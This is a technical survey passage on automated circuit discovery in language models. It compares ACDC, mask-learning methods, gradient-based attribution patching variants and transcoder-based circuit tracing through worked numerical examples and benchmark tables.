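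$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)},$$

which is zero only when the two are identical. If $G$ is the full model, $H$ the current graph and $H'$ the same graph without the edge, ACDC removes the edge when

$$D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H') - D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau .$$

An invented graph with five edges shows the procedure. The input feeds two heads, A and B. A also feeds B, which is in a later layer, and both heads feed the output. "Mary" and "John" are the only possible answers. The full model gives "Mary" a probability of 90% on the clean prompt and 10% on the corrupted one, where the two people swap roles. The threshold is 0.05.

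| Edge tested | Probability of "Mary" | KL divergence | Increase | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B → output | 30% | 0.794 | 0.794 | Keep |
| A → output | 80% | 0.037 | 0.037 | Remove |
| A → B | 40% | 0.551 | 0.514 | Keep |
| Input → B | 76% | 0.065 | 0.028 | Remove |
| Input → A | 10% | 1.758 | 1.693 | Keep |

The remaining circuit is input → A → B → output, and it gives "Mary" a probability of 76%. Its divergence from the full model is 0.065, which is above the threshold because the threshold limits the increase from each removal, not the total. Over thousands of removals, small increases can add up to a large divergence.

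The order of the tests matters too. Suppose instead that A and B were the two inputs to an OR gate. Removing the first edge tested would change nothing, so ACDC would drop it and then have to keep the other. Conmy and colleagues built a toy transformer with such a gate, and ACDC found only one of its two inputs. In a two-layer language model, they got better results by visiting each layer's heads in increasing index order, which is a little worrying because the indices are arbitrary labels.

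### How much of the hand-made circuits did it find?

ACDC's best-known result is on a task called Greater-Than, in which GPT-2 small tends to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already traced this behaviour by hand to attention heads that pick out the starting year and late MLP blocks that raise the scores of larger numbers. Conmy and colleagues report that ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges, that all 68 were in the hand-made circuit, and that they covered all five of its component types. They encoded the hand-made circuit as 262 edges, so ACDC recovered about a quarter of it.

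That was one run at one threshold. For a broader comparison, the researchers varied the threshold and checked each set of edges against the hand-made circuits. They summarised the results as the area under a curve that plots correct edges found against false ones, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5. The two rival methods were subnetwork probing, which learns which components to keep, and head importance, which ranks components by a gradient-based score. In the docstring task, a small four-layer model fills in a variable name in the documentation of Python code.

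| Task | Score that the search used | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | Head importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| IOI | Logit difference | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| Greater-Than | KL divergence | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| Greater-Than | Probability difference | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
| Docstring | KL divergence | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Docstring | Logit difference | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 |

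ACDC came first on all three tasks with KL divergence, but last on IOI and Greater-Than with each task's own score. The 68-edge run used the probability difference between years after and before the starting year, the setting that gave ACDC its lowest figure in the table, 0.461. The calculation uses pessimistic values for untested thresholds, so this figure doesn't necessarily mean that ACDC did worse than guessing. The 68-edge result therefore depended a good deal on a well-chosen threshold.

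One problem with task scores is that removing an edge can improve them. Cutting off a negative name mover raises the logit difference, so a search that maximizes that score tends to remove it. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC missed these heads at every threshold when using logit difference. KL divergence penalizes shifts in either direction, but even with it, ACDC kept the negative heads only at very low thresholds. On the IOI task, a threshold of 0.0575 kept nine heads, all among the 26 found by hand. A threshold of 0.00398 kept 443 edges, which connected the negative name movers and many previously undocumented heads.

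Some of those extra heads may belong in the circuit, because the hand-made circuits used for comparison are imperfect. When Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from their circuit and from the full model, the two usually still behaved alike. But a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit's and the model's logit differences as much as 3.09 apart, so the model must use something that the circuit leaves out.

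Tracr provides a better test because it compiles short programs into tiny transformers whose circuits are known in advance. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on two of these transformers. It recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced removed edges with zeros, but scored only 0.679 and 0.200 with corrupted values. Corrupted values had worked better than zeros on the language tasks with KL divergence, so neither choice was best throughout.

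The other drawback is speed, since every test needs another run of the model. The nine-head search took eight minutes on one GPU, with 50 prompts and a simplified graph. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) later timed ACDC on a more varied set of IOI prompts, where it took 5.2 hours with 200 prompts and 11.3 hours with 400. A model with 13 billion parameters has about 3.9 million edges, nearly 120 times as many as GPT-2 small, and each run takes longer.

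### Learning which edges to keep

Mask-learning methods consider all the components or edges together. They give each one a mask, a number between 0 and 1. At 1, the component or edge passes on its clean activation, at 0 its corrupted one, and in between a blend of the two. The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the masks to keep the output close to the full model's and turn off as many components or edges as possible. At the end, each mask becomes 0 or 1.

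Subnetwork probing, which Cao, Sanh and Rush introduced in 2021, puts a mask on each component. In the version that Conmy and colleagues adapted for circuits, training minimises the KL divergence plus a penalty for the components that the circuit keeps. A heavier penalty gives a smaller circuit. Because the masks apply to components, the method can't keep two components and drop the edge between them.

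Flexible training can also find a circuit where none exists. Conmy and colleagues scrambled the weights of a two-layer language model so that it could no longer do induction, which means continuing a sequence seen earlier in the text, and then searched it for subgraphs that imitated the original model. Subnetwork probing found some, especially when it replaced removed activations with zeros. ACDC was less prone to this. A method that can train a scrambled network to imitate a working one needs this control before its circuits can be trusted.

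Edge Pruning, the method that Bhaskar and colleagues propose, puts the masks on edges instead. The input to component $c$ becomes

$$r_c = \sum_{b \text{ before } c} \big[z_{bc}\,o_b + (1-z_{bc})\,\tilde o_b\big],$$

where $o_b$ is the clean output of component $b$, $\tilde o_b$ is its corrupted output and $z_{bc}$ is the mask. (The embedding counts as one of the outputs.) Training minimises

$$D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H) + \lambda_1(t-s) + \lambda_2(t-s)^2,$$

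where $s$ is the share of edges removed so far and $t$ is a target that rises during training. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ adjust themselves to hold the circuit to the target. Edge masks alone tended to stall before they had removed enough, so Bhaskar and colleagues added a second mask that can switch off all of a component's outgoing edges at once.

On the varied IOI prompts, Edge Pruning found a circuit with 1.2% of the edges that matched the model as closely as an ACDC circuit with 3.2%. When both methods kept about 3.4% of the edges, the circuit's divergence from the model was 0.25 for Edge Pruning and 0.92 for ACDC. Edge Pruning took 46 minutes, compared with 5.2 hours for ACDC. With 100,000 prompts, it took only 51 minutes, because the number of training steps stayed the same. It also recovered both Tracr circuits perfectly, using zeros for the removed edges, as ACDC had.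 On simpler tasks, such as IOI with a single sentence template, its advantage in faithfulness was small.

Bhaskar and colleagues then applied it to CodeLlama-13B, a model for writing code, on logic puzzles such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". When the prompt gave only instructions, a circuit of 1,041 edges scored 79.25%, against 82% for the full model. When the prompt included three solved examples, a circuit of 1,464 edges scored 87.25%, against 89.25%. The two circuits shared 653 edges, which alone scored 72.5% with the instructions and 68.25% with the examples, on a task with two possible answers. The model therefore seems to use mostly the same mechanism for both prompts.

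The accuracy figures make the circuits look slightly better than they are, because each circuit gave a different answer from the full model on about one prompt in ten. The search also needed 32 high-end GPUs. During the search, each component receives its own blend of earlier outputs, so the computer has to store those outputs separately instead of as one running sum. A circuit with a thousand edges is still hard to interpret, and Bhaskar and colleagues examined only a small region of theirs.

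Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, keep the masks but do without corrupted prompts during the search. Their method replaces a component's activation $h_i$ with

$$\hat h_i = z_i h_i + (1-z_i)\,\epsilon_i ,$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is random noise with the same average and spread as that component's activations across a batch of prompts. The objective comes from the information bottleneck, a principle for compressing data while keeping what is useful for a prediction. With $I$ for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, the aim is to minimise

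$$-I(Y;C) + \beta\, I(G;C),$$

so that the circuit $C$ reveals as much as possible about the output $Y$ and as little as possible about the rest of the model $G$. Nobody can compute these terms exactly for a language model, so training uses bounds on them. In practice it minimises the KL divergence from the full model plus a penalty that rewards noise. The components that survive with the least noise form the circuit, and an edge version works the same way.

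When selecting attention heads, IBCircuit matched the hand-made IOI circuit better than ACDC, subnetwork probing and a gradient method did. It did worse than ACDC on Greater-Than, perhaps because that task has many right answers. When selecting edges, it beat ACDC and a gradient method on both tasks. On GPT-2 XL, which has 2.2 million edges, it did better than the basic gradient method for circuits of 30,000 to 70,000 edges. Bian and colleagues didn't compare it with Edge Pruning, the most similar method.

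Bian and colleagues count doing without corrupted prompts as an advantage. It saves work, but it also gives up control over which difference the search explains. Noise removes everything a component carries, including the information that the answer should be a name, so the search may also keep components that do more general work. Bian and colleagues still used corrupted prompts to evaluate the finished circuits.

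### Learning how to search

All these methods start again for each new behaviour. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, instead uses reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, to produce one pruning policy that can work on many behaviours. At each step, the policy sees the remaining edges, their gradient-based importance scores and how faithful the circuit still is. It can remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, remove all the edges out of one component, or stop. Its reward is the change in

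$$\Phi = a\Big(1-\frac{k}{K}\Big) - b\,\max(0,\, f_{\text{target}}-f),$$

where $k$ of the original $K$ edges remain and $f$ is faithfulness, scaled so that the full model scores 1 and an empty circuit scores 0. The weight $b$ is much larger than $a$, so removing edges pays only while the circuit stays faithful enough.

Khadka trained the policy on twelve behaviours in GPT-2 small: four variants each of IOI, Greater-Than and the docstring task. Without further training, the policy found circuits for seven new behaviours. One was predicting "he" or "she" from a first name, where it kept 628 edges and reached a faithfulness of 0.997. It was less successful on a simple logic puzzle, where it kept 1,175 edges and reached a faithfulness of 0.826. Brief extra training on the puzzle reduced the circuit to 290 edges and raised its faithfulness to 0.92.

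The best evidence that something general carries over comes from policies trained from scratch on the new behaviours. Most of them produced larger circuits than the pretrained policy did, typically about 1.65 times the size, even after more than twice as much training as the pretrained policy's extra round.

ACDC is still better at finding circuits, though. Khadka compared it with the policy on ten behaviours, with a target faithfulness of 0.9. ACDC found the smaller circuit on nine of them. On IOI, for example, its circuit had 211 edges and the policy's had 1,123. On the tenth, recalling a country's capital, ACDC's faithfulness never got above 0.72, while the policy's reached 0.89.

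The policy needs about 2,500 runs of the model for each behaviour, while ACDC needs about 8,300 on average. But training the policy took around 600,000 runs, so it would have to handle about a hundred behaviours before it reduced the total number of runs. The policy's circuits for the new behaviours in this comparison came from extra training, which adds about 40,000 runs each time, more than the policy saves.

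The policy also searches only part of the graph. A gradient-based method first ranks all 32,000 edges and keeps only the top 3,000, which limits how faithful any circuit can be. For induction, Khadka had to keep about 16,000 edges to include a faithful circuit. The policy couldn't handle that many, so he left induction out.

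## How can gradients replace thousands of separate interventions?

ACDC is slow because it needs a separate run of the model for every edge it tests. Attribution patching estimates the effect of every patch from just two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimates are usually good enough to choose which components to test with actual patching, but they can be badly wrong when the output doesn't respond linearly to a component. Several later methods correct part of this error.

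### A straight-line estimate

Suppose a corrupting patch changes a component's activation from $a$ to $a+\delta$. Let $M(a)$ be the logit difference as a function of that activation, with the rest of the clean run held fixed. The exact effect of the patch is $M(a+\delta)-M(a)$. Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term of its Taylor expansion:

$$M(a+\delta)-M(a)\;\approx\;\delta\cdot\nabla_a M .$$

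The gradient $\nabla_a M$ lists how fast the logit difference changes with each entry of the activation. The dot product multiplies each rate by the change in that entry and adds the results. If a patch changes an activation's two entries by 0.5 and −1, and the gradient is (2, 3), the estimated effect is 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 3 = −2, so the logit difference should fall by about 2.

Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, gives the gradient of the logit difference at every component in a single backward pass. The full procedure is a forward pass on the corrupted prompt to save its activations, a forward pass on the clean prompt, and a backward pass through the clean run (or through the corrupted run, for restoring patches). Exact patching needs a separate forward pass for each component. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations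 to patch when Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, reads a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

Researchers can use attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, as a filter. They rank the components by estimated effect, then patch the top ones exactly. This second step reveals any effects that were overestimated. Underestimating an important component is a more serious error, because researchers then won't patch it exactly.

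### One gradient for every edge into a component

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended the method to edges. In edge attribution patching (EAP), the score of the edge from component $b$ to component $c$ is

$$(\tilde o_b - o_b)\cdot\nabla_{r_c} M ,$$

where $o_b$ and $\tilde o_b$ are the clean and corrupted outputs of $b$, and $r_c$ is the input to $c$. Because $r_c$ is a sum of earlier outputs, a small change to any one of them changes $r_c$ by the same amount. All the edges into $c$ therefore share one gradient, and ordinary backpropagation already computes it. After that, each edge costs only a dot product. The circuit consists of the edges with the largest scores, whether positive or negative.

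Ranking edges by the absolute value of their EAP scores can keep the IOI circuit's negative name movers, which ACDC missed when it used the logit difference. The negative name movers' edges mostly had positive scores, while edges from the name movers mostly had negative ones. Across IOI, Greater-Than and the docstring task, EAP matched the hand-made circuits better than ACDC on two tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence did better on the third. On the docstring task, running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges worked better than EAP alone.

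EAP can't use KL divergence as its metric. The divergence between the full model and an unpatched clean run is zero, which is its minimum, so the gradient there is also zero and every edge gets a score of zero.

### When the function is flat

The same failure can affect a single component under any score, often because of attention weights. If only one token's key changes, the weight on that token follows an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat when the weight is close to 0 or 1.

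Suppose the logit difference is $M(a)=4/(1+e^{-a})$, with $a=6$ in the clean run and $a=-2$ in the corrupted run. Patching the corrupted value of $a$ into the clean run lowers the logit difference from 3.99 to 0.48, an effect of −3.51. Attribution patching instead multiplies the slope at $a=6$ (0.0099) by the change in $a$ (−8). This gives an estimate of −0.08, which misses 98% of the actual effect.

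Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, repair this by averaging gradients along the path between the two prompts. With five evenly spaced points, the example gives:

| $a$ | −0.4 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of $M$ | 0.961 | 0.712 | 0.216 | 0.048 | 0.010 |

The average slope is 0.389, and multiplying it by −8 gives −3.11, or 89% of the true effect. More points would bring the estimate closer.

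The full method, EAP-IG, borrows from integrated gradients, a technique for measuring how much each part of an input contributes to an output. It blends the token embeddings of the clean prompt $x$ and the corrupted prompt $x'$, runs the model on each blend, and scores an edge as

$$(\tilde o_b - o_b)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_{r_c} M\Big(x'+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\Big).$$

With $m=1$, this is EAP. Hanna and colleagues use $m=5$, which takes about five times as much computation, but the amount still doesn't depend on the number of edges. The method also works with KL divergence, because the gradient is not zero on the blended prompts.

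They compared circuits in GPT-2 small on six tasks. EAP-IG improved most on EAP in subject–verb agreement, where the model continues "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, and at 100 and 200 edges, nothing remained after dead ends were pruned. EAP-IG avoided this by giving a high score to the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP block, which a faithful circuit needs. EAP-IG's faithfulness was higher by about 0.1 for small Greater-Than circuits and by at least 0.2 for recalling which country a capital belongs to.

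On IOI, both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 with the logit difference, while circuits from exact patching soon passed 0.8. But on a task about categories, such as completing "diamonds, and other" with "gems", EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit and exact patching did not. An estimate can outperform the quantity it approximates because exact patching tests each edge alone, and a good circuit depends on how edges work together. Hanna and colleagues also warn that the EAP-IG circuit may have scored well by leaving out heads that hurt the model's performance.

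### When effects cancel

Kramár and colleagues deal with flat attention curves more directly. For each query or key, they calculate exactly how the patch would change the attention weights, then use the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for every query and key takes less computation than two forward passes.

Their other correction is for cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers, which may have opposite signs. Suppose a neuron's direct effect is +2 and its indirect effect is −1.8, for a total of 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, a tenth of the true value.

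The correction, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's $L$ layers, each time blocking the gradient through one layer's contribution to the residual stream. With $\hat I_\ell$ for the estimate when layer $\ell$ is blocked, the final score is

$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}|\hat I_\ell| .$$

Suppose the model has 12 layers, and the neuron's whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 2, blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and blocking each of the other ten gives 0.02. The score is 2.2/11 = 0.2. It matches the true total only by coincidence, but the neuron is no longer near the bottom of the ranking.

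AtP\* is attribution patching with both corrections. In the largest model of the open Pythia family, Kramár and colleagues highlight three important neurons that ranked low without GradDrop. For two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, as expected if direct and indirect effects cancel. The third had no direct effect, so its low estimate may instead come from cancellation between indirect paths.

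Cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt, so GradDrop helps less when researchers average over many prompts. Kramár and colleagues therefore suggest AtP\* for a single pair of prompts. For many pairs, they suggest using only the attention correction for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons. To check for components the ranking has missed, they also suggest patching random subsets of the low-ranked components exactly and using the results to calculate a statistical upper limit on the effect any one of them could have.

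### Replacing the gradient

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with values from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique first developed to explain image classifiers. This technique passes the output score backwards through the network, dividing each component's share, or relevance, among its inputs. The rules for dividing it are designed to keep the total the same from layer to layer.

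Gradients don't conserve the total at activation functions such as SiLU, which many recent models use. SiLU multiplies its input $x$ by $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. For an input of 2, the output is 1.76, but the gradient is 1.09, and multiplying it by the input gives 2.18, which is more than the output. RelP treats $\sigma(x)$ as a constant, so its coefficient is 0.88, and 0.88 × 2 gives the correct 1.76. It does the same for attention weights and for the number by which a normalisation layer divides its input. Where a model multiplies two signals together, RelP gives each half the relevance, because the ordinary gradient would credit each with the whole product.

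RelP takes the same three passes as attribution patching. Conservation doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate, though, because RelP multiplies its coefficients by the change in an activation rather than the activation itself. Holding the attention weights constant also makes RelP leave out effects that act through those weights, such as the S-inhibition heads' effect on where the name movers attend in the IOI circuit.

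### How close the estimates come

| Method | Components | Correlation with exact patching |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | Edges of the four-layer docstring model | About 0.52 |
| EAP-IG | Edges of GPT-2 small, six tasks | Above 0.8 on every task |
| Attribution patching | MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, IOI | 0.006 |
| RelP | MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, IOI | 0.956 |

The figure for EAP comes from the $R^2$ of 0.27 that Syed and colleagues report. They conclude that EAP overestimated effects by about a factor of two. The error was largest for edges from the embeddings, where the logit difference changed quickly at first and then levelled off.

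Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with attribution patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. RelP had the higher correlation throughout. The difference was largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream, and smaller for attention outputs, perhaps partly because the attention weights were fixed. Nanda had earlier suggested that attribution patching fails on the residual stream because patches there are large and pass through nonlinear normalisation. Kramár and colleagues likewise expect better estimates for single heads and neurons than for whole layers.

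A high correlation with exact patching does not guarantee a reliable ranking. EAP-IG correlated better with exact patching than EAP did on all six tasks, but its errors were not consistently smaller, and EAP came closer to the exact ranking across all edges. EAP-IG agreed better with the exact ranking only among roughly the top 50 edges, which may matter most for a faithful circuit. Li and Subramani also found that RelP and EAP-IG can produce widely different circuits for the same task.

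The evidence for AtP\* covers only how well it ranks components. Kramár and colleagues measured how many forward passes it took to find and verify the components with the largest true effects in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching needed fewer passes than the alternatives they tried, such as patching random groups of components, and AtP\*'s corrections usually reduced the number further. Attribution patching did only slightly worse when the two prompts were unrelated pieces of text, so it doesn't seem to need carefully matched prompts.

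Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, examine where the error comes from. The largest term that attribution patching leaves out is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta ,$$

where the matrix $H$ describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes. In three families of models, this curvature was between 2 and 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Most of the error therefore arises further downstream. Correcting for the neuron's curvature alone gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

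One proposed fix is to add the missing term to the estimate, and to treat the original estimate as unreliable if that term is relatively large. In the S-shaped example, the missing term is −0.31, about four times the original estimate of −0.08, so the warning works. But adding it gives only −0.39, when the true effect is −3.51. Dividing the patch into five steps and correcting each one gives a much closer estimate of −3.68. On the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the five-step version reduced the error by up to 82%.

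The practical benefit of this correction is less clear. Each correction takes a forward pass and two backward passes, and the formula seems to require a separate correction for each component. If so, it would take less computation to patch a suspect component directly, which needs only one forward pass and gives the exact effect.

### Explaining the answer to one prompt

These methods usually average their scores over many prompts for the same task. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) instead look for the circuit behind a model's answer to one prompt, such as a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Exact methods are too slow to do this routinely. ACDC took about five hours on one IOI prompt in GPT-2 Large, while EAP and EAP-IG took less than ten seconds.

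For the corrupted prompt, Wu and Barez replace the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" and keep the four options. The circuit should then show how the model connects the question to the options and leave out components that only handle the format.

EAP-IG works less well on single prompts. In GPT-2 small, a 1,000-edge circuit for one IOI prompt recovered less than half of the model's performance on average, compared with about 65% for a circuit based on the whole task. On astronomy questions in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, EAP-IG needed about 100,000 of the model's 386,713 edges to beat a random selection. Averaging over more points along the path didn't help. Wu and Barez blame gradient noise, which tends to average out over many prompts, and scoring edges separately when their effects combine.

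The usual faithfulness score is also unstable on single prompts, because it divides by the gap between the clean and corrupted scores, which can be tiny. For one marketing question, the model scored −0.04 on the clean prompt and −0.16 on the corrupted one, and a circuit scored 0.10. Its faithfulness came out at 2.15, where 1 is meant to be perfect. Wu and Barez replace this with

$$1-\min\left(\left|\frac{M_{\text{clean}}-M_{\text{circuit}}}{M_{\text{clean}}-M_{\text{corrupted}}}\right|,\,1\right),$$

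which stays between 0 and 1 and penalises a circuit for doing either better or worse than the full model. The marketing circuit scores 0.

One way to find better circuits is to have another language model write nine paraphrases of the question, run EAP-IG on all ten versions to build a circuit from each, and keep the circuit that scores best on the original question. With 5,000 edges, 1.3% of the total, circuits chosen this way scored about 0.6 on MMLU questions. EAP-IG on the original question alone needed about 200,000 edges to do as well. In a model with 8 billion parameters, circuits with 5,000 edges scored 0.4 on the astronomy questions. Averaging the edge scores over the ten versions did not produce this improvement.

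Choosing the best of ten circuits with the same question and measure used to score the winner inflates its score. This doesn't explain the whole gain, because the best of ten random circuits stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges. But adding random noise to the edge scores, or swapping some edges at random, also produced small faithful circuits, though fewer than paraphrasing did. Part of the gain therefore comes from having more attempts, and the winning circuit may be only one of several that reproduce the answer. For one IOI prompt, Wu and Barez compared the task's circuit with six found from the prompt and its paraphrases, each limited to 500 edges, and only 66 edges appeared in all seven.

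## How are circuits traced through learned features?

Circuit tracing describes a language model's answer to one prompt as a graph of learned features, which tend to stand for things a person can name, such as "Texas". Researchers replace the model's MLP blocks with a more readable approximation, compute how much each feature contributes to the next, and then test the graph by changing features in the original model. The method has revealed intermediate steps that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. But its developers say it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and it doesn't explain why attention heads attend where they do.

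### Finer units than heads and neurons

Most of the circuits described so far consist of attention heads and MLP blocks. The edges between them show where information flows, but not what that information is. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Circuit Tracing* that components with interesting roles in particular behaviours also do many unrelated jobs on other text. Single neurons have the same problem, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model spreads each concept over many neurons because it has more concepts to represent than neurons.

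A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate the concepts again. It takes an activation $x$ and computes

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and $z$ has many more entries than $x$. Training pushes $\hat x$ towards $x$ while keeping nearly all of $z$ at zero. Each entry of $z$ is a feature, and researchers label it by looking at the text that activates it most strongly.

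SAEs describe the model's state at one point, so they are awkward for tracing a computation. Thousands of neurons lie between a feature before an MLP block and a feature after it, and how they respond to the first feature depends on everything else in their input. A transcoder uses the same equations as an SAE, but it is trained to predict the block's output from the block's input instead of reconstructing $x$. Its features can therefore replace the neurons when tracing a circuit.

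### Removing gender from a classifier

Samuel Marks and colleagues showed in 2024 that SAE features were useful for finding circuits. Their method, sparse feature circuits, trains SAEs on the residual stream and the outputs of attention layers and MLP blocks. It then uses attribution patching, or a version that averages gradients along a path, to estimate each feature's indirect effect on the output. Whatever the SAEs fail to reconstruct stays in the graph as an error term, so researchers can see how much of the behaviour the features miss.

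In their best-known test, Marks and colleagues used a classifier that read short biographies and predicted whether the person was a professor or a nurse. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier learned to rely largely on gender. The researchers found the features that contributed to its predictions, used the features' labels to judge which ones concerned gender, and ablated those. The classifier then relied much more on profession. Retraining it with those features still ablated brought its accuracy close to that of a classifier trained on balanced data, even though neither the ablation nor the retraining used balanced data.

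This is a stricter test than reproducing a behaviour, because a circuit of mislabelled features would not have shown what to remove. But it requires a person to recognise the unwanted features, which is easier for gender than for a cue nobody has thought of.

### A stand-in for the MLP blocks

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer, but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $a_{\ell'}$ lists the feature activations at layer $\ell'$, the approximation of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

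$$\hat y_\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a_{\ell'} .$$

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) lets each feature write to multiple layers because models often repeat the same feature from layer to layer. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT merged them into features at layer 1. In one comparison, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps long with a CLT and 3.7 with separate transcoders.

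Merging can hide interactions between features. In the same example, the separate transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another, but the CLT graph does not. If this reinforcement also happens in the original model, the CLT graph oversimplifies the model's computation.

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The largest had 10 million features for the small model and 30 million for Haiku, with an average of 88 and 235 active at each token. When the researchers swapped the CLT in for every MLP block of the small model, its top prediction matched the original's on half of a set of prompts. (They had chosen prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, to exclude trivial ones.)

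A match on half the prompts is not enough to explain any particular answer. For each prompt, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model, which differs from the first one in two ways:

- It freezes the attention patterns and the numbers that the normalisation layers divide by, at the values they took in the original model.
- It adds an error term at every layer and token, equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's approximation.

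The replacement model's output now matches the original model's exactly by construction, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but diverges from it elsewhere.

Freezing leaves nothing nonlinear between one feature and the next, so each feature's contribution has an exact value. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

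$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\,\ell})^\top J_{\ell\to t}\,u_t ,$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the vector that $s$ writes at layer $\ell$, and $u_t$ is the direction that $t$ reads. The matrix $J_{\ell\to t}$ describes how the residual stream and the frozen attention heads carry a vector from the first place to the second. Adding up all the edges into $t$ gives its input, and $t$ becomes active if the total exceeds a threshold. Unlike attribution patching scores, these edges are exact, although what they describe exactly is the replacement.

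### A small graph by hand

Suppose the prompt is "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and only four features are active: "Dallas", "capital", "Texas" and "say Austin". This example uses invented numbers, sets every threshold to 1, and omits contributions too small to matter.

| Target | Source | Activation × weight | Contribution | Share of target's input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Dallas | 4 × 0.5 | 2.0 | 80% |
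| Texas | Error term | | 0.5 | 20% |
| Say Austin | Texas | 2.5 × 0.8 | 2.0 | 50% |
| Say Austin | Capital | 3 × 0.5 | 1.5 | 37.5% |
| Say Austin | Dallas | 4 × 0.1 | 0.4 | 10% |
| Say Austin | Error term | | 0.1 | 2.5% |
| "Austin" logit | Say Austin | 4 × 1.5 | 6.0 | 75% |
| "Austin" logit | Texas | 2.5 × 0.8 | 2.0 | 25% |

The contributions to "Texas" add up to 2.5, which is its activation, and those to "say Austin" add up to 4. The logit is 8.

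A feature's influence on the answer is the sum over all its paths to the logit, where the strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. "Texas" reaches the logit directly (25%) and through "say Austin" (75% × 50%), so its influence is 62.5%. "Dallas" has 62.5% × 80% through "Texas" and 75% × 10% through "say Austin", which makes 57.5%. The two error terms together come to about 14%, and nothing in the graph explains where that part of the answer came from. (Real graphs can include negative contributions, and the calculation uses their absolute values.)

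We can also use the graph to predict the effect of an intervention. If we set "Dallas" to zero, the input to "Texas" falls to 0.5, below the threshold, so "Texas" turns off. "Say Austin" then falls by 2.4 to 1.6, and the logit falls from 8 to 2.4. "Capital" should not change.

### From millions of edges to a diagram

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output and remove the least influential, then do the same for the edges. Their usual settings reduce the nodes about 10-fold and the edges about 500-fold, and lose around 20% of the explained behaviour. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

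Researchers do the last reduction by hand. In one example, the small model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three active features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D matters here, so a researcher merges the three into one group, called a supernode, and does the same for the rest of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically, but no single method produced all the groupings they needed. They also leave out features that are necessary but uninteresting, such as those that only indicate that a prompt is about arithmetic.

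The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers test it by changing features in that model. They typically set a group of features to a negative multiple of their normal activations, then check whether downstream features and the output change as the graph predicts.

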